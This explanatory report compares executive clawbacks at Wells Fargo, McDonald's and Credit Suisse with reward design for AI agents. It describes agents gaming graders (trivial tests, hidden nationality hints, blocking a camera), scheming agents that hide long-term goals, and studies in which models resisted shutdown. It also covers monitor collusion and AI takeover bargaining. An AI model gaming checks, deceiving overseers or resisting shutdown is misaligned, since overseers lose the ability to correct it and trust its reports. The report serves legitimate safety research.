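### Wells Fargo, McDonald's and Credit Suisse

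Macy's had to do little more than apply a formula. In the three cases in the table, someone had to decide whether people deserved to lose much larger sums.

| | Wells Fargo | McDonald's | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accounts opened without customers' consent | Relationships with employees that the chief executive allegedly hid | State aid to the bank |
| Evidence | Regulators' findings, then an outside law firm's investigation | Emails and photographs on company servers | Managers' rank, with no individual fault shown |
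| Who decided | Independent directors | The board, which sued and then settled | The Swiss government |
| Timing | 19 days after a public fine, then six months later | Two years after the dismissal | Two months after the rescue |
| Amount | $69 million from the chief executive | $105 million | 62 million francs from about 1,000 people |

In September 2016, regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the American bank Wells Fargo $185 million. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The independent directors soon cancelled $41 million of chief executive John Stumpf's unvested shares. They took back another $28 million in April 2017, after their law firm reported its findings. Remesal puts the total at four times Stumpf's annual pay.

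Wells Fargo's directors acted quickly once the fine was public, but the *Los Angeles Times* had already described the sales pressure in 2013. By late September 2016, Congress was questioning Stumpf on television, and sparing him would probably have hurt the directors more than penalising him. Executives at a bank whose problems attract less attention might reasonably expect more leniency.

In November 2019 McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee. It classed the dismissal as "without cause", which let him keep share awards worth tens of millions of dollars. An anonymous tip the following July led the company to search its servers. It then sued, alleging that Easterbrook had hidden sexual relationships with three other employees and lied to its investigators. Under a settlement in December 2021, Easterbrook returned cash and shares worth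 $105 million. The board might have avoided the lawsuit by freezing the awards in 2019 until it had searched the servers.

The Swiss case raises the opposite worry, that a payer will penalise people who did nothing wrong. In March 2023 the government helped rescue the bank Credit Suisse, which its rival UBS took over. On 23 May the finance ministry cancelled all outstanding bonuses for the executive board, half of those for managers one level down and a quarter of those for the level below. The executive board had already waived its variable pay, Swissinfo reported.

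Twelve former Credit Suisse managers, none of them from the executive board, appealed together and won in March 2025. The Federal Administrative Court's *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025) explains that the bonuses were contractual claims, which the constitution protects as property, so the state needed a clear law to cancel them. The judges held that Article 10a of the Banking Act allowed measures only while the aid lasted, and all the aid had ended by August 2023. They added that neither the ministry nor UBS had shown that any of the twelve had caused excessive risks through wrongdoing, although the legal question did not depend on this.

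Bluewin's *Federal Court halts bonus payments to former CS managers* reported that Switzerland's highest court suspended that ruling during the appeal. In a judgment published on 15 October 2026, the court reversed the ruling and upheld the cuts. The judges found that Article 10a was a sufficient basis for the cuts and that public money should not pay for bonuses from the years in which the crisis developed. La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026) reported that the bank's later repayment of its emergency loans was not decisive.

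The cuts may be lawful and still provide a weak incentive. A careful manager two levels below the board lost the same 25% as a reckless one, so her good conduct did not reduce her loss once the bank had failed. The law gave her reason to want the bank to survive, but as one manager among a thousand, she could do little to prevent its failure.

The order was also small beside the losses that deferral in shares had already caused. The finance ministry (EFD) fact sheet *Massnahmen des Bundesrates zu variablen Vergütungen Credit Suisse / UBS* values the deferred pay of all Credit Suisse staff at 2.76 billion francs when the bank awarded it and 635 million when the ministry issued its order. The fall in the share price had therefore cost employees about 34 times the 62 million francs that the government cancelled, without any committee having to decide on it.

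### Getting money back

The Swiss government could not order anyone to return bonuses that Credit Suisse had already paid, because private law governs those claims. It could only tell the bank to examine whether recovery was possible (Federal Council, 2023). Rotzinger (2026) reports in *Keller-Sutter durfte CS-Bankern die Boni streichen* that Credit Suisse paid 32 billion francs in bonuses over the ten years before its collapse. The government cancelled the equivalent of about 0.2% of that amount.

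Companies that try to recover paid bonuses face several obstacles. One is tax. Macy's, for example, had to recover the pre-tax excess even though it had withheld tax from the bonuses. An executive who has spent the money may have to sell a house or borrow. Wage law can also protect her. California generally forbids employers to take back wages they have already paid, which gives an executive an argument against a clawback that her company adopted by choice.

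Lawsuits are slow and expensive. McDonald's took 16 months to reach a settlement, even with $105 million at stake and unusually good evidence. A contested claim for $193,000, the median recovery under Rule 10D-1, could easily cost more than it brings in.

Pay is even harder to recover from executives who have left. Two companies in Borges's survey gave up on recovery, and one of them said it could not contact its former executives. Being unable to contact them is not in itself one of the rule's three exceptions. Other companies avoided the problem by cancelling bonuses or shares they had not yet delivered.

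### What makes the threat believable

Pay is easiest to revoke when the company still holds it, as malus allows. In Remesal's model, a company that could always recover pay in full would pay bonuses early and rely on clawbacks, while one that expects to recover only part of the money may do better to defer some pay as well. The evidence fits the model, because companies that could least rely on their boards to enforce a clawback apparently kept more pay at risk in advance. The extra sensitivity of unvested pay that Remesal found at companies with few independent directors was about 34%, while at companies with the most independent boards the sensitivity fell by about 26%.

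A clear trigger makes it harder for a board to ignore grounds for revoking pay or to invent them. The consequences have to be clear too. Nobody could dispute that Credit Suisse had received state aid, but the case took almost three and a half years because Article 10a was unclear about whether a pay cut could remain in force after the aid ended.

Holding the money also makes unfair cancellation easier, so it matters who decides. After taking over Credit Suisse, UBS argued in court for cancelling the bonuses that Credit Suisse had owed. A company that promised to give any cancelled pay to charity would not gain by cancelling it, but its shareholders would then have less reason to press a lenient board to act. An outside arbitrator, chosen in advance and paid the same whatever the verdict, would have no colleague to protect and no money to save. But the arbitrator would know less about the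 business than the directors do, and would depend on them or on a regulator to bring the case.

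## Delayed reward in the training of AI agents

Developers also use rewards to train AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the score a reward, although the agent receives nothing it can spend. A chief executive knows her contract, wants the money and can change her plans before anyone pays her, whereas a training reward affects behaviour by changing the agent itself, and only after it has acted.

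### Whether a model wants its reward

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and is not generally what the agent tries to get. If a developer rewards a robot for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the routines that led it to find and collect rubbish. The robot may then seek rubbish rather than reward. A contribution to *When is reward ever the optimization target* replies that training can also produce a planner that aims at reward, even if the training algorithm can't plan. For example, evolution produced people who can plan, though it can't plan itself.

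According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely exploit loopholes to score well, for example by writing the expected test answers into their code. Turner answers in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that such behaviour doesn't show that models want reward, because a model may simply have learned a habit of cheating on tests.

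Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found more direct evidence by changing what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders as preferring one style of Python code and the developer's leadership as preferring another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The later the version, the more its copies tended to use the style that graders supposedly preferred. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty.

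Some models therefore come to act rather like employees who know how their boss awards bonuses. The experiment doesn't show whether they pursue high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else.

Much of the economics of deferred pay depends on wants that a model may lack. Executives ask for extra pay to wait and to bear risk, leave for better offers and hedge their shares, but a model need not do any of these. What a reward measures, and when, still matters in training. If the score omits something valuable, training favours agents that neglect it, whether or not they want a high score.

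### Discounting and the problem of credit

An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which a training process adds up an agent's reward. Developers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, once for each step of delay:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its value, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. Raising the factor to 0.999 increases these weights to 90% and 61%. The developer chooses the agent's discount factor, whereas a company has to pay an impatient executive to wait.

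A longer horizon also makes training harder, because the later a reward comes, the harder it is to tell which action led to it. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions while writing a program and receives a single reward at the end if the program works. One early decision, about how to store the data, raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. A simple algorithm makes every decision in a successful run more likely, including the bad ones, and relies on these errors averaging out over many runs.

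It would take about 200 runs with each way of storing the data to tell a real difference from chance. If the better choice added only one percentage point, it would take about 20,000. A grader who understood data storage could score the decision at once and might need only a few examples.

Boards face a similar problem when they judge a chief executive by the share price. But the executive already understands the business and can work out which decisions will matter in five years, while an AI agent may have to learn which decisions matter from its rewards.

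### Why developers want agents that can do long tasks

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) expects strong pressure to train agents that pursue results months away, such as higher profits next year, because customers want such results. Agents can already complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, and defines a model's "time horizon" as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The time horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead an agent's goals reach.

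Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the figure rose from about five hours to about 12 between two models released two and a half months apart, although the plausible range for the second estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. An agent four times as fast as a person would work unaided for about ten hours on such a task.

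Agents are weaker at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take years to confirm.

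### Goals that outlast the episode

Boards defer pay so that executives will care about distant results, but an AI developer may have good reason to want an agent that cares only about immediate ones. An agent that cares only about its score in a five-minute episode gains nothing from a plan to seize control of its own grading in six months. An agent with a longer-term goal might be what Carlsmith calls a schemer, behaving well throughout training so that developers leave the goal intact, then pursuing it once it has more power.

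Whether an agent's goals go beyond the episode depends on what counts as the episode. Developers usually pick a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actually penalises an agent for ignoring the consequences of an action. If training runs from January to July, this period can't exceed six months, because later events can't affect the training.

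An agent can learn to seek reward beyond what its developers treat as a single episode. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could each day take one point for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent. The developers treated each day as a separate episode, so the agent should have kept the point. It did under one common training method, but under another it learned in some runs to give the points away about 90% of the time.

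An agent can also acquire goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. Goals don't naturally come with time limits, and an agent that learns to collect gold coins for ten minutes may learn to want coins in general. Carlsmith's main argument against expecting this is that training never directly rewards such a goal and penalises it whenever it reduces reward within the episode. For example, an agent with five minutes to solve a maths problem might instead write a letter urging mathematicians to solve it within a century. The agent would score badly, so training would make such letters less likely. But this correction may fail once an agent understands its training, because it can then hide its longer-term goal and solve the problem.

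The same argument applies whether an episode lasts five minutes or a month, since neither length rewards an agent for caring about the next century. Carlsmith still suspects that long episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, because they train an agent to think about distant consequences, and that skill could serve a goal with no time limit. Carlsmith admits that this is partly a hazy intuition. The idea is plausible, but no experiment in *Scheming AIs* tests it.

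### MONA

An agent can also help with a long project without caring about the outcome, provided that someone else judges whether each step is promising. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method based on this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA counts only the immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later:

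score for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The method targets tricks that take several steps. In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. The grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. It then scored the program by how many of the model's own tests it passed. The score for the tests carried a tenth of the weight. The table assumes that the model's code would pass 60% of thorough tests and all trivial ones, and ignores some small penalties.

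| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later score for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training counts when the agent writes tests | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| What MONA counts when the agent writes tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests. It earned high scores, but its programs did badly on better, held-out tests. The MONA agent scored lower in training and wrote better programs. The grader did not detect the trick in either case, but MONA gave the agent no incentive to learn it.

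In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and used that difference in tone to decide whom to reject. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

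A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty probably wasn't why the ordinary agent hid nationality. The agent still used hints when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty.

The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected the box falling in, so an agent could score twice by first blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the first two rows below from the original experiment's published data and added the third.

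| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, with an overseer that learned from examples | 0% | 11.9% |

In the third row, the agent mostly failed at the task, so it may have avoided cheating only because it could do so little. Heath trained it for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. The result is therefore weak evidence of how MONA would perform with a well-trained but imperfect overseer. Farquhar and colleagues had more success when they added random errors to a perfect overseer's forecasts. The agent could still do the task honestly, although it had to look several steps ahead when the errors were large.

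### Foresight in the overseer or in the agent

Deferred pay gives an executive a reason to use her own foresight, which is valuable because she usually knows more about the company than the board does. MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead. A board that followed it would pay the chief executive every quarter for decisions that looked wise to the directors, and nothing for how they turned out. This would fail in Stein's model, because outsiders can't see the research she cuts. The approach is more feasible with an AI agent whose every step is recorded, especially since the overseer can spend weeks studying one step before training continues.

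The main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first thought was a mistake. MONA would probably have discouraged that move. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect forecasts MONA would find the best strategy. With an expert's forecasts, it does at least as well as the expert. The agent's ability is therefore limited to somewhat above the overseer's.

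MONA also doesn't stop tricks that take a single step. The coding agent could still write the expected answers into its program, and an agent trained to win approval could still flatter or mislead its overseer. A developer can divide the work into smaller steps that are easier to judge, but a very capable agent might do serious harm in one of them.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating. That advice looks weaker now. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the model's time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. METR did catch them, however, so detection hasn't stopped working.

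### Waiting for the real outcome

A developer could instead wait for the results of an agent's work before scoring it. This would catch mistakes that an overseer misses, such as a loan that looks sound but defaults two years later. It would also catch some flattery. Farquhar and colleagues describe a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show overseers a simulation of what an agent's advice would lead to before they score it, so that pleasing but false advice would lose its advantage.

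Training AI agents on real outcomes is slow because it needs many rounds of trial and adjustment, each followed by a wait for results. With a year's wait after each, 50 rounds would take 50 years. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, newer models will handle tasks ten times as long by the time the first scores arrive. Even a year may be too short a wait, since bad decisions at banks often take longer to discover.

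Delayed scoring also lengthens the incentivized episode. If the score depends on profit a year later, training favours anything the agent does in that year to raise reported profit, including tampering with the figures. Farquhar and colleagues saw a small version of this in the loan task when they replaced the overseer's forecast with the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The agent resumed hinting at nationality, and the copy acted on the hints. Carlsmith adds that if developers change old scores, an agent might learn to want them never to be edited, which is a goal with no end date.

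Developers could instead use late outcomes to judge the overseers. They would score the agent at once on the overseers' forecasts, check those forecasts a year later and rely more on the people or models that had forecast well. The agent's own results would not change its score. But an overseer that learns to predict good results may also learn to approve of cheating that produces them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a prediction market in which traders spot the hidden nationality in a loan summary, correctly expect a high score and bid up the approval. Someone would still have to check how the agent got its results.

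## Revocable reward and AI agents that accept correction

Some AI agents may come to want rewards that arrive long after the work, whether or not their developers intended it. Overseers who could cancel such a reward would have a hold over the agent, much as a board has over an executive with unvested shares. The hopeful argument for using that hold rests on three premises:

1. The agent values a reward that it will receive later.
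2. Its overseers will cancel the reward if they find evidence of bad conduct, and will otherwise pay it.
3. The agent has no other way to get the reward, or anything it values as much.

If all three are true, the argument goes, the agent will behave well and accept correction.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a developer and an AI system to a principal and an agent, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies ideas from corporate governance to AI. This report's comparisons with malus, good leavers and hedging go further than either work, and are inferences from the economics of pay.

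### Whether the premises hold

A board can assume that a chief executive wants a promised $1,000 next year, but a developer who promises the same to an AI agent can't assume that the agent wants it. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes this as a basic difference between the two fields, because AI developers have to give the agent its goals. The threat of cancelling later rewards won't deter an agent that has no interest in them, though such an agent also has no reason to protect them.

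Overseers also have to recognise bad conduct. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a badly specified reward as an incomplete contract, one that leaves out some situations. Contracts between people are incomplete too, but laws and social norms fill many of the gaps. An executive whose bonus depends on profit knows she may not bribe a safety inspector, even if her contract never mentions inspectors. An AI agent might not know this unless it has learned the same norms, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can fill these gaps the way people do.

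A cancellable reward also gives the agent a reason to influence the evidence or the person evaluating it. If a misbehaving agent stands to lose a reward of 100, and can cut the chance of detection from 80% to 30% by keeping misleading records or winning over its evaluator, the deception is worth 50 to it. Doubling the reward increases the expected penalty for misconduct but also doubles the value of hiding it. Executives have a similar reason to resist a restatement that would trigger a clawback.

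Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, would rather build an AI agent that has no reason to look for ways to mislead people than penalise it for deception. They argue that a penalised agent would look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

Using AI systems as monitors creates a further problem, according to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026). In its model, aligned AIs give part of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones give nothing but lose some of their resources if monitors catch them. Suppose aligned AIs give up 10%, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones and take 40% of their resources. Misaligned AIs then lose 20% on average, more than aligned ones give up, so they die out. But if the monitors come from the same population and 60% of it is misaligned, the chance of detection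 falls to 20% and the average loss to 8%. Misaligned AIs then do better than aligned ones and spread.

The agent may also have another way to get what it wants. An agent with an outside source of money or computing power would lose little if its overseers cancelled its reward, just as an executive with a collar loses little if the share price collapses. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a misaligned AI that wants zinc to make paperclips. It buys the zinc if humans can credibly threaten to punish theft, and otherwise steals it. The threat is credible only if punishing the AI would leave humans better off than letting it steal. In the model, the AI can't escape punishment, an assumption that becomes less plausible as AI systems grow more capable.

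### Forfeiture as a motive to resist

Even if all three premises hold, an agent that behaves well to earn its reward may resist correction for the same reason. Suppose an agent will receive 100 at the end of a long project, but nothing if its overseers stop it first. Trying to prevent the stop pays whenever

cost of resisting < 100 × chance of success

If resisting a stop has a 10% chance of success, the agent gains on average by resisting as long as the attempt sets it back by less than 10. The overseers can't deter it by threatening to cancel the reward, because the stop would cancel it anyway.

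The table is based on the assumption that an agent loses everything if it resists and fails. The result changes if the agent is treated like a good leaver, an executive who keeps her unvested awards when she leaves.

| What the agent keeps if it accepts a stop | Expected reward if it accepts | Expected reward if it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| The full 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 120 | 120 | 10 |

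In the second row, the agent has good reason to accept the stop. In the third row, it also accepts, but the compensation is too generous. The agent receives 20 more for being stopped than for finishing the project, so it has a reason to cause a stop.

Good-leaver terms can't cover every case, however. An agent that has misbehaved expects to lose its reward if overseers stop it to investigate, so it still has a reason to resist. These are the cases in which stopping an agent matters most. The overseers could let it keep part of the reward for stopping peacefully, but that would weaken the penalty for misconduct.

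Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that, under certain conditions, agents patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. The more patient they are, the more they will give up. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up as much as 18 now for a 50% chance of saving a reward of 100 due in 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would give up as much as 45. Similarly, in Laux's model, executives' fear of forfeiting unvested awards undermines the patience that long vesting is meant to encourage.

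### Compensation that makes an agent indifferent

Soares and colleagues studied this problem with a simple model. An agent acts, its programmers may then press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. It has one score for its normal task and another for shutting down properly. If the shutdown score is too low, the agent will accept some loss on its task to keep anyone from pressing the button. If the score is too high, it may deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it.

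Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adds compensation to the shutdown score:

compensation = expected normal score without a stop − expected shutdown score with one

An agent that expects a reward of 100 from its task and 10 from shutting down receives 90 in compensation if it is stopped. If the expected reward from the task rises to 150, the compensation rises to 140. The agent expects the same total whether or not it is stopped, so it won't give up any reward to make a stop more or less likely. This resembles a severance deal that pays an executive exactly what she would have earned by staying.

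The calculation has to start before the agent reaches the point where humans can stop it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that matches only what the agent expects once it gets there. The agent can still gain by avoiding that point or by turning itself into an agent without a stop button.

Soares and colleagues also found two flaws in the full version. One is that the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown system working, because the compensation would offset any harm to its shutdown score. For example, if it writes software to control building machinery, it won't accept even a tiny loss on its task to make the machines obey a shutdown command.

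The other flaw is that the agent can benefit by arranging a stop whenever things go badly. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. It could build an arm that presses the stop button on tails. Then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a stop becomes 10. Compensation for being stopped matches that score, so the agent gets 10 however the coin lands. In the same way, an executive whose severance equalled average pay in the years when nobody dismissed her would gain by getting herself dismissed in every bad year.

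*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a later design and argues that it avoids these flaws, but only under certain conditions. For example, the agent's normal task must not itself reward tampering with the button, and developers must also take physical precautions.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, take the opposite approach and suggest building AI systems whose only final goal is to shut down. A system that gained dangerous abilities might use them to turn itself off, which would warn its developers. It might also threaten people to make them shut it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this problem. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* examines when such a goal would be a good idea.

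### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept being stopped because it learns something from it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot wants what its human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore leaves the off switch alone even without a reward for doing so.

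*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that whether a robot should wait for the human depends on the human's judgement and the robot's doubt about its plan. In the example, waiting is the best choice as long as the human makes the wrong decision less than 40% of the time. If the robot were 95% sure that its plan was good, the human would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time. But a robot with too much doubt keeps asking and gets little done.

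*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that information only one side has can also lead an AI to avoid shutdown, even when the human is rational and both want the same thing. For example, an agent that has read a document its overseer hasn't seen might expect her to stop a good plan by mistake. Deferred pay is most useful when the executive knows more than the board, so this problem matters for agents that do long, specialised work.

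Soares and colleagues raise the deeper objection that uncertainty doesn't help if developers have told the agent to learn the wrong thing. They imagine an agent that is built to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is uncertain only about how to produce it. It might study which drugs work best, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It wouldn't count people's complaints as a reason to stop.

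### Agents with no preference for a longer run

Thornley (2025) proposes removing the agent's interest in how long it runs. Such an agent would prefer a better five-day run to a worse one, and likewise for ten-day runs, but would have no preference between any five-day run and any ten-day run. It would therefore not give anything up to postpone a shutdown. Utility indifference, by contrast, keeps the agent's interest in future reward and tries to offset it exactly.

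*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes tests of this idea by Cullen and colleagues. They trained agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button postponed the end of the game. The agents learned to choose between short and long games almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

Thorstad objects that this sacrifices useful work. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it to collect both available coins, while Thornley's agent presses it only about half the time. If the longer game offered a thousand coins, Thornley's agent would still be no more likely to press the button. This could be a serious drawback for a project that takes years, because the agent might not renew the computing contract it needs to finish.

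Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard to achieve as Thornley's theorems suggest. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that respects people's wishes would dislike ignoring an urgent request to stop, and the request is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. This argument is persuasive for an agent that cares at least somewhat about people, but not for one that wants only its deferred reward, because that agent would learn from the request only that its reward is in danger.

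### Tests on current models

Evidence on whether current models accept shutdown is mixed. In a 2026 study discussed by Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still avoided it in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in the three models they tested once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been confusion.

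In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models. They inserted a request to stop into records of software work and gave each model a way to check that the request was genuine. Models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the type of work. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

Being able to verify requests made a large difference. On the command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 obeyed every request it could verify but ignored 23% of those it couldn't. Some models made the opposite mistake of obeying fake requests, and an agent that stops for anyone who tells it to isn't safely under its overseers' control. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests that the researchers had planted in files.

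Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. An executive close to her vesting date would also have the most to lose from dismissal, so one might expect resistance to grow as the work progresses. On one set of tasks it rose from 0.3% early in the record to 1.2% near the end, but on the command-line tasks it peaked around the middle and then fell. Biyani and colleagues did not promise the models any later reward, so their results don't show how forfeiture would affect an agent that wanted one.

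### Paying AI systems

Several researchers have proposed real payments to AI systems, partly because a system with nothing to lose has little reason to cooperate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and powerful AIs could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Both sides could then make many small trades, and a side that attacked would lose the benefits of future trade. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would do little to prevent conflict on its own, since it wouldn't create this continuing trade.

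An AI that owns property also has something courts can take away. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AIs, whose assets the law could confiscate if they misbehaved. This is closer to clawback than to malus, because the AI would already hold the assets and so might hide them.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs to prefer modest, likely payments to large, risky gains, and draws its own comparison with the pay of hedge fund traders. An AI that simply wanted as many resources as possible, and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would want more than half the universe to cooperate. The proposal would instead train it to value w dollars at

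u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Under this formula, even unlimited wealth is worth no more than 1, so a 50% chance of taking over is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise, $394 is enough to buy its cooperation. The other figures below come from the same formula.

| Chance the AI gives to payment | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | No amount is enough |
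| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 90% | $81 |

The AI's trust therefore matters more than the size of the payment. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends deferring payment for work that is hard to judge, such as research on AI safety, until humans can evaluate it. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, a five-year wait raises the payment needed from $394 to about $633. But if the wait also lowers the AI's trust from 60% to 45%, no payment will work. Delay gives the payer better evidence, as in the model by Hoffmann and colleagues, but makes the promise harder to believe.

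The proposal would pay the $394 as a wage of about 10 cents a day, which creates the forfeiture problem again. *Making deals with early schemers* points out that an early misaligned AI should expect more capable systems to replace it. If it expects to be retired in a week, it has only about 70 cents of wages left to lose. To keep its cooperation, the company would have to pay the rest of the $394 when it retired the AI, much as a good leaver keeps her shares.

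### Whether an AI could believe the promise

AI companies may find it even harder than boards to make binding promises to pay, because an AI usually can't sue. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that humans control much of what an AI sees and remembers, so it can't easily check what they tell it. Researchers have also made false offers to AIs in experiments, which gives later AIs a reason to doubt real offers.

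*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* nevertheless argues for paying AIs generously in the distant future, when humans may be much richer and able to easily check which AIs cooperated. Unlike rewards given in training, late payment could reward good conduct that nobody can detect at the time. It could also encourage a misaligned AI to confess, whereas rewarding confessions in training would teach even well-behaved models to say they were misaligned.

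Such distant promises are the hardest to guarantee. A comment on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* warns that an AI company may not have the power to keep them, and that making them could damage trust in other human promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon and verify. It seems better to start with these deals, since small payments made on time would give AIs a reason to believe larger promises later. Companies could also put money into an independent trust with a legal duty to pay, so that an AI wouldn't have to rely on the company's goodwill.

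Payment may still fail with the most powerful systems. An AI that is almost certain it could take over won't think payment is more likely than success, however honest the company is. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training could make fairly small models more risk-averse, even in situations unlike those in training, but left open whether their preferences were coherent enough for payment to secure their cooperation. Researchers can test such preferences with gambles of up to $100,000, but they can't safely test them by giving an AI a real chance to take over.
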